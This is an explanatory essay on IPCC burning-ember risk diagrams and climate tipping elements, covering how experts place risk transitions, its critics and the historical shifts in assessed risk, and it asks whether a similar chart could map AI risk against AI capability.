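# Burning-ember diagrams and climate tipping elements as models for charting AI risk

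## Two ways climate science describes rising danger, and the question for AI

Climate scientists have two main ways of describing how danger grows as the planet warms. One is the burning-ember diagram, a vertical bar drawn against a scale of global temperature. Its colour changes from white through yellow and red to purple as experts judge the risk to be higher. Researchers who study tipping elements ask the narrower question of how much warming would make a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, begin a self-sustaining change. Either approach might be used to chart risk from artificial intelligence, with the capability of AI systems in place of temperature.

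The best-known ember diagrams come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created it in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. The IPCC says it conducts no research of its own. Volunteer experts read thousands of new papers each year and summarise what scientists know, how far they agree and where more work is needed. Other experts and governments review the drafts. The latest full set of embers is in the Sixth Assessment, whose volume on impacts came out in 2022, and it will remain the latest for some time. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in December 2026 governments agreed a budget for the coming year but postponed until March their talks on when the Seventh Assessment will appear.

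### The word "dangerous"

The need for such a picture goes back to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in May 1992. Article 2, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, states that the ultimate objective is to stabilise the amount of greenhouse gas in the air at a level low enough to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic interference" (dangerous interference caused by humans) with the climate. The pace should let ecosystems adapt naturally, keep food production out of danger and allow sustainable economic development. The convention does not define "dangerous", and Article 2 sets no numerical limit.

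Science alone cannot define dangerous climate change. According to the IPCC (2007), scientists assess which impacts go with which levels of greenhouse gas or warming, and policy-makers decide which of those impacts are significant enough to count as dangerous. The IPCC expected the answer to shift with scientific knowledge, social values and political priorities. The review *Article 2 of the UNFCCC* covers several proposed definitions, and the examples of danger behind them imply different warming limits. Someone who cares most about coral reefs, for example, will want a lower limit than someone who looks mainly at world economic output.

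In its Third Assessment Report of 2001, the IPCC responded by showing risk at different levels of warming. According to *Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, the team writing the relevant chapter concluded that no single measure could capture all the risks that mattered to policy. Economic loss, the number of people affected and damage to ecosystems all mattered, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. So the team sorted the risks into broad classes, which they called reasons for concern. Early drafts had three classes, and the team later added extreme weather and the distribution of impacts.

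They also had to pick an axis. Article 2 is about greenhouse gas concentrations, but they chose global mean temperature because many studies of climate impacts could be related to it, and it could be related back to concentrations. This axis leaves out the speed of warming. Warming of 2°C sits at the same height on the bar whether the world reaches it in the 2050s or in 2100, although the slower rise would give people and ecosystems more time to adapt.

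### The five reasons for concern

The IPCC has kept the same five classes ever since. In the current definitions, which come from Pörtner, Roberts and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, they are:

1. Unique and threatened systems, which can exist only in a narrow range of places and conditions. Coral reefs are an example.
2. Extreme weather events, such as heatwaves, and the harm they do to health, livelihoods, property and ecosystems.
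3. Distribution of impacts, meaning harm that falls disproportionately on particular groups, for instance on people in poorer countries with less protection against drought.
4. Global aggregate impacts, which add up harm across the world in one measure, such as the number of species lost.
5. Large-scale singular events, which are large, abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes, such as the disintegration of an ice sheet.

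The classes overlap, so the five bars cannot be added into a total. Damage to ecosystems, for example, counts heavily in both the first and the fourth. The overlap is deliberate in a way, because each class includes something that another would leave out. A flood that ruins a poor coastal district may barely change a global sum of money, but it still counts in the third class.

### What "risk" means here

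Since the Fifth Assessment of 2014, IPCC authors have traced climate risk to three components. A hazard is a physical event or trend that may cause harm. Exposure is the presence of people, ecosystems or property in a place where the hazard could reach them. Vulnerability is their propensity to suffer if it does. A common shorthand treats risk as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

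The shorthand correctly shows that if any of the three is zero, there is no risk. A heatwave over an uninhabited salt flat, for example, kills nobody. But Pörtner and colleagues write of "dynamic interactions" among the three, and the experts who colour the embers do not multiply three numbers.

So the same temperature can bring different levels of risk. For 2021 to 2040, Pörtner and colleagues conclude with high confidence that climate risks depend more on changes in exposure and vulnerability than on differences in hazard between high and low emissions scenarios. Plotting risk against temperature therefore requires assumptions about exposure and vulnerability. The embers for the five reasons for concern assume low to no adaptation, meaning that people continue to make the small, local, piecemeal adjustments they make today. They also leave out harm caused purely by population change and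 harm caused by responses to climate change, such as food shortages where energy crops take over farmland.

### Reading one ember

The 2001 diagrams had three levels of risk. The Fifth Assessment added a fourth, purple, according to the database of all the IPCC's embers in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025). The criteria below are the ones O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues used for the Sixth Assessment in *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*.

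| Level | Colour | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | White | No impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change |
| Moderate | Yellow | Impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change with at least medium confidence |
| High | Red | Severe and widespread impacts, high on at least one of the criteria for a key risk |
| Very high | Purple | Very high risk of severe impacts that are largely irreversible or come from persistent hazards, combined with limited ability to adapt |

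The criteria for a key risk are the size, likelihood and timing of its consequences and how well people or ecosystems can respond. "Medium confidence" is the middle of five levels, from very low to very high, that the IPCC uses to rate the evidence and agreement behind a finding. These levels do not measure how likely the outcome is.

The three boundaries in the table are based on different criteria. The change from white to yellow depends on evidence, so a real harm that nobody can yet trace to climate change stays white. The change from yellow to red depends on how severe and widespread the harm is, and the change to purple also depends on whether anyone can undo it or cope with it. Red is therefore not a fixed multiple of yellow. White does not mean safe, and the 2001 diagram used the colours of a traffic light without the green so that no part of the bar would give that impression.

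The ember for unique and threatened systems plots risk against warming above the average temperature of 1850–1900, which stands in for the pre-industrial climate. The bar is white up to 0.4°C, then shades into yellow by 0.7°C, with the midpoint of the change at 0.5°C. A range like this, over which an ember passes from one level to the next, is called a risk transition. The next transition, from yellow to red, runs from 0.7 to 1.2°C, with its midpoint at 0.9°C. The last, from red to purple, runs from 1.2 to 2.0°C, with its midpoint at 1.5°C. Because each transition begins where the previous one ends, this ember's colour changes continuously from 0.4 to 2.0°C.

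Coral reefs account for much of the ember's shape. Scientists first detected climate impacts on reefs in the 1980s, at about 0.4°C of warming. In 2015 and 2016, with warming around 0.9°C, half the coral died in shallow-water reefs across the northern and central two-thirds of the Great Barrier Reef. The IPCC projects that reefs will decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C. O'Neill and colleagues have very high confidence in the first two transitions and high confidence in the third. They also drew a line across the chart at 1.09°C, the average warming of 2011–2020, to separate observed impacts from future risks.

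### Tipping elements

Ice sheets belong to the fifth reason for concern, and they also illustrate tipping. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level. When warm seawater melts the sheet's edge, the edge retreats. In places it retreats onto deeper ground, where thicker ice flows into the sea faster and causes further retreat. Beyond some amount of warming, this loop could continue even if temperatures stopped rising. Zommers and colleagues cite observations suggesting that such a retreat has already begun.

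A tipping element is a large part of the climate system that could pass a tipping point, the condition beyond which a change sustains itself. Armstrong McKay and Loriani (2023), in *Earth system tipping points*, identify more than 25 parts of the Earth system with tipping points, including ice sheets that could commit the world to several metres of sea-level rise. They add that estimates of the thresholds often span a large range.

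A tipping point is a claim about mechanism, whereas a transition on an ember is a judgement about harm, so the two need not coincide. Deaths from heat may rise steadily with every tenth of a degree and turn an ember red without any self-sustaining process. An ice sheet may pass its tipping point and then take many centuries to melt. O'Neill and colleagues give less weight to risks that unfold very slowly, although they still give some weight to a very large or irreversible change in the distant future. The ember may therefore change colour at a different temperature from the one at which the ice sheet tips.

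### A chart of risk is not a danger line

In the 2001 report, the colours of each ember blend into one another partly because the temperatures "are not intended to define absolute thresholds". The place where an ember turns red therefore should not be read as the point where danger starts. The bars also reach the same level of risk at different temperatures. Unique and threatened systems reach very high risk at a midpoint of 1.5°C, while extreme weather reaches it at 2.0°C, with only medium confidence. Setting a single threshold requires choosing a bar, a colour and an acceptable chance of being wrong.

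Those choices are political. When the IPCC revised the framework for its 2007 report, it drew up seven criteria for identifying what mattered and applied six. It left the seventh, the importance of the system at risk, to policy-makers. Governments later settled on a number when they agreed in Paris to hold warming "well below 2°C". Zommers and colleagues credit IPCC reports with informing that goal, which is a much weaker claim than saying the reports discovered the limit.

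Tipping points look more like objective boundaries, since whether an ice sheet has a threshold doesn't depend on anyone's values. But each element would have its own threshold, and someone would still have to decide how much losing that element matters.

### The question for AI

Could a burning-ember diagram for AI replace temperature with capability, and the five reasons for concern with kinds of AI harm? Capability means what AI systems can do, and one candidate for the axis is a capability index, a single number that summarises a system's performance across many tests. Each kind of harm, such as cyberattacks carried out with AI, would have its own bar, white at the bottom and perhaps purple at the top.

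Burning-ember diagrams can chart risk against quantities other than temperature. The database that Marbaix and colleagues compiled includes a few embers drawn against sea-level rise or the concentration of carbon dioxide. It is harder to say whether AI capability would work as a risk driver, the quantity against which risk is drawn. Temperature was suitable because researchers could relate it both to studies of harm and to the gases that governments had agreed to limit. Capability would need comparable links to harm and to something governments could agree to limit.

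For a bar to turn yellow, investigators would have to detect a harm and attribute it to AI with at least medium confidence, which is difficult when a new technology has a short record. Risk also depends on exposure and vulnerability. If an AI system became able to find flaws in widely used software, the risk would depend on how many computers run that software and how quickly their owners repair it. The same score on a capability index could therefore correspond to quite different levels of risk in different years. An AI ember would have to include an assumption about defences, much as the climate embers assume low to no adaptation.

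AI would have a tipping element if some process in its development or use, past a certain point, kept itself going without further outside push. An obvious candidate is AI systems that speed up the building of better AI systems. An ember chart for AI could be drawn even if no such process exists, just as the climate ember for extreme weather can turn red because of heat deaths alone.

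## How experts build a burning-ember diagram

Six temperatures determine the shape of a burning ember, because each of its three risk transitions has a starting and a finishing temperature. Some teams add a midpoint to each transition, and recent ones also state how confident they are in each transition. A drawing program can colour the ember from these numbers, but experts must use their judgement to choose the temperatures. Since 2001, the IPCC's experts have become much more explicit about how they choose them.

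### The 2001 meetings

Smith, Schellnhuber and colleagues published the first embers in *Vulnerability to Climate Change and Reasons for Concern* (2001). Their team included physical, biophysical and social scientists. They read the published studies of climate impacts, debated them at authors' meetings and revised their conclusions after experts and governments commented on drafts. They decided by consensus where each colour should change. According to Zommers and colleagues, the team followed no systematic procedure and kept no systematic record.

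The team worked with coarse bands of warming: small (about 2°C), medium (2–4°C) and large (more than 3°C). Because the bands overlap, a sharp line between yellow and red would have implied too much precision, so the team blended the colours. The blending also reflected uncertainty about how far people would adapt, weaknesses in the impact studies, and the possibility that other experts might have judged the same studies differently.

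At the Second World Climate Conference in 1990, people discussing long-term climate targets used traffic-light colours for levels of risk. The 2001 team replaced green, which suggested safety, with white to represent impacts that were roughly neutral or small in either direction.

For the Fifth Assessment, authors from across the impacts volume named 102 key risks. The ember team sorted these into eight groups, matched the groups to the five reasons for concern and set the transitions by consensus, as before. Readers could now trace a colour to risks described in other chapters, though still not to any one expert's estimate. In *IPCC Reasons for Concern regarding climate change risks* (2017), O'Neill, Oppenheimer and colleagues checked these judgements against newer studies, confirmed most of them and rated the confidence in the transitions.

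### The land report's protocol

In 2019 the IPCC published a special report on climate change and land, with burning-ember diagrams for risks such as crop failure, wildfire and water scarcity. *Risk management and decision-making in relation to sustainable development Supplementary Material* (Hurlbert, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team made them. The team used expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting, comparing and combining the judgements of specialists. They based their procedure on two existing methods. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately and anonymously, see how the group answered, and then revise their answers. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a trained facilitator leads a small group in discussion until its members agree.

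Before they began, the team decided and wrote down the research question, who could take part, what material the experts would see, and how to collect and analyse the answers. This makes it harder to adjust the method after seeing where the colours fall.

Next they built a shared database from more than 300 journal articles. Its main table has columns for the kind of risk, the region, the climate scenario, the scope for adaptation, and the impact at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5°C of warming. Many of the cells are empty, because few studies report impacts at every level of warming. Some of the filled cells are only rough. For example, one study found that rice yields fell by 10% for each 1°C rise in night-time temperature during the dry season. The table lists losses of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% for the five levels of warming, although the study's rate would give 45% at 4.5°C. The study's rate is also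 for night-time temperature in a rice-growing area, whereas the ember's axis shows the global mean temperature.

Despite its gaps, the table ties the colours to evidence. The experts could place a transition at 2°C because other researchers had already estimated what happens to harvests, forests or coasts at about 2°C. An AI ember would need a similar table.

The experts then agreed on what each level of risk meant in numbers. They counted a risk as moderate, for example, if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people, or to affect between 50 and 300 million hectares of land. Without such a rule, a crop scientist and a hydrologist could both write "high" and mean different things. The experts still had to choose the numbers, and Zommers and colleagues, several of whom worked on the land report, think the report could have set out its measures more clearly.

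Eight of the report's authors, from different chapters, regions and disciplines, took part in the elicitation. In the first round, each gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the temperature of every transition, and wrote down their reasons. The organisers removed the names, combined the answers and plotted the spread. In the second round, the experts looked at the plots and could change their numbers. Usually they went back to the literature on transitions where their estimate differed from the others.

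In the third round, a facilitator led a discussion. For each ember, one expert explained where the transitions should go and cited the supporting studies, and the group discussed each transition until they reached consensus. They spent much of the discussion deciding what counts as a limit to adaptation, because the criterion for very high risk depends on it, and how to weigh very different types of evidence, such as crop models and economic models. Agreement on the limits to adaptation narrowed the ranges for the change from red to purple.

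In the ember for the stability of food supply, for example, estimates for the white-to-yellow and red-to-purple transitions drew closer together between the first and second rounds, while those for yellow to red hardly changed. The group still ended with a single range of 0.9–1.4°C for yellow to red, so most of the agreement on it must have come from the open discussion. Participants no longer had the protection of anonymity at that stage, and the outcome depended on the facilitator giving minority views a proper hearing.

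### Narrow ranges and high confidence

Experts placing a risk transition must decide how wide a range to give it. A narrow range gives governments more information, but the experts can be less confident that the change of colour falls inside it, just as someone guessing a stranger's age can be less confident in "between 38 and 40" than in "between 30 and 50". According to Zommers and colleagues, the land group looked for a compromise, making each range as narrow as they could while keeping the highest confidence they could.

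The table gives the change from moderate to high risk for five of the risks that Hurlbert and colleagues list.

| Risk | Warming at the transition | Width | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal degradation | 1.1–1.6°C | 0.5°C | High |
| Food supply stability | 0.9–1.4°C | 0.5°C | Medium |
| Crop yields at low latitudes | 1.2–2.2°C | 1.0°C | Medium |
| Nutritional quality of food | 1.9–2.2°C | 0.3°C | Low |
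| Soil erosion | 2.0–3.5°C | 1.5°C | Low |

The trade-off between a narrow range and high confidence applies within a single risk, where the evidence is the same. The group could probably have claimed more confidence about nutrition by giving a wider range. Across different risks, confidence depends more on the quality of the evidence. The range for soil erosion is five times as wide as the one for nutrition, and the experts still had low confidence in it. A reader who sees only a long, gentle blur on the diagram cannot tell whether the experts were unsure or expected the risk to rise slowly.

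Experts can get around the trade-off by giving two ranges for the same transition, a narrow one inside a wider one, with more confidence in the wider. O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues did this for global aggregate impacts in the Sixth Assessment. But Marbaix and colleagues note in the supplement to their database that, as of May 2024, no IPCC report had drawn an ember this way.

Confidence also tends to fall towards the top of the bar. Marbaix and colleagues counted the ratings for all the embers of the Sixth Assessment cycle and found high or very high confidence in about 40% of transitions. They found low confidence in about 15%, mostly for transitions to very high risk. Experts almost never give very high confidence to any transition except white to yellow, for which they can usually point to events that have already happened.

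### Scoring coasts in the ocean report

A second special report in 2019, on the ocean and frozen regions, included embers for sea-level rise. In *Sea Level Rise and Implications for Low-Lying Islands, Coasts and Communities*, Oppenheimer, Glavovic and colleagues (2019) built a scoring system instead of using anonymous rounds. They applied it to four kinds of coast: rich cities, crowded atoll islands, large farmed river deltas in the tropics, and Arctic communities. For each, they relied on published studies of real places, such as New York, Rotterdam and Shanghai for the cities.

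The system has nine metrics. Five of them raise the risk:

- the density of people and buildings
- damage to natural buffers such as reefs and beaches
- flooding
- erosion
- salt in soil and fresh water

The other four lower it:

- engineered defences such as sea walls
- restoration of ecosystems
- relocation away from the shore
- measures to limit the sinking of the land

The experts first scored how much each metric adds to today's risk, on a scale from 0 to 6, with negative scores for metrics that reduce it. They then considered sea-level rises of 43, 84 and 110 cm by 2100, and at each step changed a metric's score by up to three points. They added the nine scores without weights and read the risk level from a scale of 0 to 75. A total of about 29 to 37 means high risk, and about 38 to 46 is the transition from high to very high. The team also added an "extremely high" level, which the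 other embers lack, because risk could still increase on some coasts where it is already very high.

For atoll islands with 84 cm of sea-level rise and no major new effort to adapt, the experts gave 10 points for density, 9 for damaged buffers, 11 for flooding, 8 for erosion and 6 for salt, which makes 44. Subtracting 2 points for existing sea walls and 1 for existing restoration gives a total of 41, between high and very high.

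They then scored the same islands under a "maximum potential response", in which governments do everything technically possible and meet few financial, social or political obstacles. Better defences now lower the score by 4 points and large-scale relocation lowers it by 6. Restoration doesn't lower it, because corals would struggle to keep up with the rising water and mangroves would lose their habitat. The total falls to 34, which is still high risk.

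| Coast | Recent past (1986–2005) | 84 cm, little new effort | 84 cm, maximum response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich cities | 6 | 22 | 7 |
| Crowded atoll islands | 18 | 41 | 34 |
| Tropical farmed deltas | 12 | 26 | 19 |
| Arctic communities | 18 | 36 | 30 |

Rich cities can bring their score almost back to where it started. The other three kinds of coast cannot, even on these generous assumptions.

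Scoring lets a critic find the number they disagree with. Someone who thinks large-scale relocation on atolls is unrealistic can remove its 6-point reduction, which raises the total from 34 to 40 and moves the ember back into the transition to very high risk. The land report's protocol does not allow this check, because its final ranges came from a discussion.

The scores have their own weaknesses. They are added without weights, so a point for salty groundwater counts as much as a point for flooding. Zommers and colleagues write that the link between the totals and actual risk needs further validation. A single score can also hide large differences within a group. Malé, the capital of the Maldives, scored −4 for its massive sea walls, while South Tarawa in Kiribati scored −2 for its poorer defences, and the group as a whole received −2. The system also leaves out changes in storms. The IPCC,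 which reused these embers in the Sixth Assessment's synthesis report, warns that the risks could be higher if, for example, cyclones become more intense.

### One risk drawn twice

Experts can make their assumptions about adaptation visible by drawing two embers for the same risk. The land team did this with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, storylines that climate researchers use to describe how societies might develop. They compared SSP1, which has effective government and slow population growth, with SSP3, which has slow economic growth and high inequality.

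For food security, the change from white to yellow occurs at 0.5–1.0°C under both SSP1 and SSP3. The world has already passed through that range, so society's future path can't alter this change. Under SSP3, the risk becomes high between 1.3 and 1.7°C and very high between 2.0 and 2.7°C. Under SSP1, it doesn't begin to turn high until 2.5°C, and it never reaches very high in the range the experts assessed. The gap is larger for desertification, where the risk stays moderate throughout under SSP1 but is high by 1.5°C under SSP3.

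A study in the land database by Byers and colleagues (2018) shows why. They estimated how many people in drylands would be exposed and vulnerable to water shortage in 2050. With 2°C of warming, they found 82 million under SSP1 and 864 million under SSP3. Going from 1.5 to 3°C of warming makes much less difference in their results, adding 15 million people under SSP1 and 136 million under SSP3.

Adaptation accounts for only part of the gap between two such embers. Marbaix and colleagues point out that people in SSP1 have less adapting to do because they are less exposed and less vulnerable from the start, while people in SSP3 need to adapt a great deal and are poorly equipped to do it. The IPCC has no agreed definition of "high adaptation", and its chapters have used the term in different ways. For the Sixth Assessment's chapter on Europe, for instance, the experts judged how effective individual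 measures would be and then combined them.

Experts have assessed only 29 of the risks in the IPCC's embers, a little more than a quarter, at two or more levels of adaptation. For the human systems assessed this way, high adaptation lowers the median risk at 2°C of warming from high to moderate. No ember for an ecosystem has a high-adaptation version.

The land team also drew a pair of embers for a risk that comes from fighting climate change. The axis is the area of land that farmers would plant with energy crops by 2050, and the risk is to food, water and ecosystems. The risk becomes high between 6 and 8.7 million km² under SSP1, but between 1.5 and 3 million km² under SSP3. Because this axis measures how widely people use a technology, it is a closer precedent than temperature for some possible AI axes. AI embers could also come in pairs, one for weak defences and one for strong.

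### Every ember in one database

The data file that Marbaix and colleagues published in 2025 contains 178 embers. Almost 90% of the IPCC's embers come from the Sixth Assessment cycle, which began with a special report in 2018. The IPCC had not published the numbers for the older embers, so researchers measured the temperatures from the printed diagrams, with an error of about 0.1°C.

To summarise so many embers, Marbaix and colleagues turned the colours into a risk index. Undetectable risk is 0, moderate is 1, high is 2 and very high is 3. Fractions stand for the blurred parts. If the colour changes evenly across a transition, the index at temperature *T* is

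index = lower level + (*T* − start) / (end − start)

where "start" and "end" are the temperatures at which the transition begins and finishes. Suppose that an ember passes from moderate to high between 1.5 and 2.5°C. At 2°C its index is 1 + (2 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5), which is 1.5.

The index was applied to 121 embers, excluding the five reasons for concern and all the high-adaptation versions. The median risk reaches moderate at about 1°C of warming, which the world has already passed. It rises from moderate to high between 1.5 and 2°C in the regional embers, and between 1.5 and 2.3°C in the global ones. At 1.5°C, about a third of the risks are at least halfway from moderate to high. By around 3.2°C, the median regional risk is very high.

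These results changed little when Marbaix and colleagues gave every chapter the same weight, so that chapters with many embers no longer counted for more. The results are also close to the separate embers for the distribution of impacts and for global aggregate impacts. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers concede that part of it may be chance, and the two sets of experts drew on much of the same literature. Most chapter teams drew embers only for risks they had identified as potentially severe, so the 121 embers are not a random sample of climate risks, and "half of the embers" does not mean half of everything that climate change might affect.

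### Averaging three embers

Marbaix and colleagues report both the median and the mean of the index, and they trust the median more. The table illustrates why with three invented embers, all read at 2°C. The third column uses the index as they define it. The last column uses a different scale, on which each level is ten times as bad as the one below, so moderate is 1, high is 10 and very high is 100.

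| Invented ember | State at 2°C | Index | Tenfold scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reefs | Very high | 3 | 100 |
| Harvests | Halfway from moderate to high | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Roads | Moderate | 1 | 1 |
| **Mean** | | **1.83** | **35.5** |
| **Median** | | **1.5** | **5.5** |

The mean is 1.83 on the index, just below high, but 35.5 on the tenfold scale, well above high. Nothing about the reefs, harvests or roads has changed; the tenfold scale gives the reefs a much larger score than the other two. The median is the harvest ember on both scales, and it stays halfway between moderate and high.

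The ordinary index therefore assumes that high risk is twice as bad as moderate risk, and very high risk three times as bad. The IPCC defines the levels in words, so the colours do not imply these ratios. A steeper scale might well be more realistic, but Marbaix and colleagues accept that any choice of steepness would be partly arbitrary. The median avoids most of the problem because it depends only on the order of the risks.

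The index also has a maximum of 3. If the world in the example warmed to 3°C, the reefs' index would stay at 3 however much worse they became. Above 3°C of warming, many of the real embers are already at the maximum, so their mean index is below the median.

### What the colours leave out

A similar problem affects every bar below its top level, because an ember cannot show risk growing within a level. The ember for low-latitude crop yields becomes fully red at 2.2°C and stays the same red until 3.0°C. Another study in the land database estimates wheat losses at about 6% per degree of warming. At that rate, losses would keep growing between those two temperatures, but the colour would not change.

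An ember also doesn't show how fast the warming comes, a limit the 2001 team knew about when they chose their axis. Viner, Ekstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the dynamic nature of risk in climate change assessments*, criticise the treatment of time more broadly. They argue that climate scientists took the formula of hazard, exposure and vulnerability from disaster research, which looks at much shorter periods, and often treat its parts as fixed. In Bangladesh, for example, people have become less vulnerable to flooding over recent decades, and a calculation that includes this shows risk rising much more slowly than one that holds vulnerability constant. Viner and several co-authors also worked on the land report, whose paired embers partly address this criticism. But each of those embers shows a whole storyline as one bar, so a reader can't see when vulnerability changes.

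In the Sixth Assessment, experts drew regional embers for Africa, Australasia, Europe, North America, the Mediterranean and the polar regions, but not for Asia or for Central and South America. A missing ember does not mean a low risk. The team writing about mountains identified key risks and could estimate the level of some, but judged the evidence too limited for a diagram. The gaps may also distort totals across regions. Many of the regional risks that reach very high by 3°C are in Australia and New Zealand. This may be because the region has fragile ecosystems such as coral reefs, or because the experts on that chapter judged risks more severely than others did.

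### The charge of subjectivity

The main criticism of embers is that they depend on expert judgement, and one team may judge more harshly than another. During work on the Fourth Assessment, some participants objected that the choice of the five reasons for concern and the placing of the colours both relied too heavily on such judgement. That report's impacts volume included no updated diagram of the five, and its authors published one afterwards in a journal. In 2016 Michael Oppenheimer, who later co-led the sea-level chapter of the ocean report, wrote with two colleagues that the IPCC's use of expert judgement was "application dependent, controversial and implemented differently across chapters and reports". Other critics wanted the IPCC to publish the full range of its experts' views, including their disagreements. The criticism matters more because assessed risks have mostly risen from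 one report to the next, and a sceptic can ask whether the rise reflects new climate evidence or only a change in the experts.

The older defence of the Fourth Assessment's judgements was that they had passed three rounds of peer review and that governments had approved the summaries. Reviewers can catch a claim that the literature does not support, but they have little to examine if nobody recorded how the team chose 1.5°C over 2°C.

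Structured elicitation is a better answer. Anonymous first rounds make it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the others. Written reasons and a shared database let outsiders see which studies the experts relied on, and criteria fixed in advance make it less likely that each expert will use "high" to mean something different. Zommers and colleagues claim only that these steps "may have reduced" bias, and many of them had helped to make the embers in question. A direct test would be to give two separate groups the same database and rules and measure how far apart they placed the transitions.

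They also suggest improvements such as using a moderator from outside the chapter team, choosing a more varied group of experts, and combining the ocean report's scores with the land report's anonymous rounds. Another option, used in medicine and engineering, is the Classical Model, in which organisers first ask the experts questions with known answers and then give more weight to the judgments of those who do well. The land protocol had no such step. Reviews of elicitation methods haven't found one that is best in general.

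Rigorous elicitation can also be hard to do. The team for the Sixth Assessment's chapter on Central and South America included an ember diagram in its second draft but removed it from the final version. It told reviewers that it had difficulty carrying out the elicitation.

Part of the criticism would apply even to a perfect procedure. When the land team counted harm to fewer than 1 million people as moderate, they were partly deciding how much harm is a lot. A protocol records that decision, so people who would choose a different threshold can object.

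## How the assessed risks moved from one report to the next

Experts assessed the five reasons for concern in 2001, after the 2007 report, in 2014, in 2018 and in 2022. They placed the colours afresh each time, so the series shows how expert judgement on one question changed over two decades. Most of the colours moved down the bars because experts came to expect the same level of risk at less warming. The biggest drop came between the first and second assessments.

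### How far the colours moved

The second set of embers comes from Smith, Schneider and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing dangerous climate change through an update of the ... "reasons for concern"*. Like the 2001 team, they measured warming from 1990, by which time the world had already warmed by about 0.6°C. Mahony and Hulme (2012) point out in *The Colour of Risk* that the report of a 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen therefore had to mark the 2°C limit, which counts from pre-industrial times, at about 1.4°C on these embers.

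The table shows the temperature, in °C above the pre-industrial level, at which each ember passes from yellow (moderate risk) to red (high risk).

| Reason for concern | 2001 report | 2009 update | Sixth Assessment cycle (2018–2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 1.6–2.6 | Just above 0.6 to about 1.6 | 0.7–1.2 |
| Extreme weather events | 1.6–2.6 | Starts just below 1.6 | Below 2.0 |
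| Distribution of impacts | Starts at 2.6–3.6 | Starts at 1.6–2.6 | Close to 1.5–2.0 |
| Global aggregate impacts | Starts at 2.6–3.6 | Starts no higher than just above 2.6 | Close to 1.5–2.3 |
| Large-scale singular events | Above 4.6–5.6 | Starts at about 3.1 | Below 2.0 |

Some entries in the last column are approximate. The figure for extreme weather is an upper limit, because that ember is already halfway from high to very high risk at 2.0°C. The ranges for distribution and aggregate impacts come from the median regional and global embers, which Marbaix and colleagues found to be quite close to these two reasons for concern.

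Zommers and colleagues cite a study that measured the first big shift by averaging the midpoints of the five transitions from moderate to high risk. The mean fell from 2.85°C in the 2001 report to 1.5°C in the 2009 assessment, which was based on the 2007 report. The study most likely counted warming from 1990, because the positions in the table, counted from that year, average roughly 2.5°C for 2001 and 1.5°C for 2009. In that case the mean fell from about 3.45°C to 2.1°C above the pre-industrial level, and the study's 1.5°C is not the same temperature as the 1.5°C limit in the Paris Agreement.

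The ember for large-scale singular events accounts for about two-fifths of the fall in the table's average. Its threshold for high risk kept falling, from about 5.5°C above pre-industrial levels in 2001 to below 2°C in the 2018 special report.

Zommers and colleagues describe the transitions to moderate and high risk as relatively stable across several reports for two of the embers, unique systems and the distribution of impacts. Smith and colleagues, however, lowered the start of red on all five embers. These descriptions can both be right if the two embers changed little after 2009, which is consistent with the table. Between the Fourth and Fifth Assessments, new studies showed how warming and ocean acidification together damage coral over the long term, which gave experts more confidence in one transition but did not lead them to move it.

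The ember for extreme weather moved the other way for a time, with its risk levels appearing at slightly higher temperatures in the Fifth Assessment than in the 2009 update. Zommers and colleagues warn against reading much into such small differences, because the 2001 team used broad temperature bands.

These shifts also affect research that uses the embers as data. In 2004 Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider used the temperature at which each 2001 bar turned red as an estimate of where danger begins. According to Mahony and Hulme, the pair calculated that climate policy could cut the probability of dangerous warming from about 45% to nearly zero. The same method would have started from lower thresholds with the 2009 bars.

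### The diagram missing from the 2007 report

Early drafts of the 2007 report had a placeholder for an updated diagram. Mahony and Hulme interviewed 11 scientists who had worked on the embers. Those who wrote the 2007 chapter said they had been reluctant to adopt the 2001 framework wholesale because they had a large and fast-growing literature of their own to assess. Late in the drafting, some of them decided that an update would be useful after all, and they presented one at the plenary session where government delegations were considering the impacts volume.

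By then the chapter contained no version of the diagram, and delegations objected on that procedural ground. Schneider, a coordinating lead author of the chapter, later said that "four fossil fuel dependent countries accepted the text but refused the figure", apparently because they found it too much of a judgement. He did not name them in that remark. Grist's *Why you should believe the IPCC, part 134992653* quotes a *New York Times* blog post by Andrew Revkin, in which report authors identified the main opponents as officials from the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

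Some scientists objected that the bars were too vague or subjective, and some governments found them too unnerving, according to the lead authors interviewed for *Climate 'Embers' Burning Brighter* (2009). Mahony and Hulme add that the drafting timetable was tight and that senior figures in the working group had their own objections. Hot Topic's *Keep it subdued* reports that several authors later regretted not pushing harder.

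The procedural objection had some force, since nobody could check the colours against a figure in the chapter. But governments approved a written update of the five reasons for concern even though it rested on the same kind of expert judgement, which suggests that judgement was not the whole problem. A row of bars with the red visibly lower than in 2001 makes the change much harder to overlook than a paragraph does.

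Mahony (2015), in *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity*, reconstructs the diagram's history from interviews and documents. He argues that what counts as objective depends on the scientific and political setting in which people view an image. Some people embraced the embers and others rejected them, and they were used to argue both for and against the existence of a global threshold of danger. In the doctoral research behind the article, Mahony counted 274 comments that 16 governments sent on the 2007 chapter. The United States sent 39% of the comments and wrote 54% of the words, often criticizing concepts in detail, whereas countries with fewer resources mostly corrected wording or asked for more attention to local conditions. So governments had unequal influence over the chapter even before the plenary.

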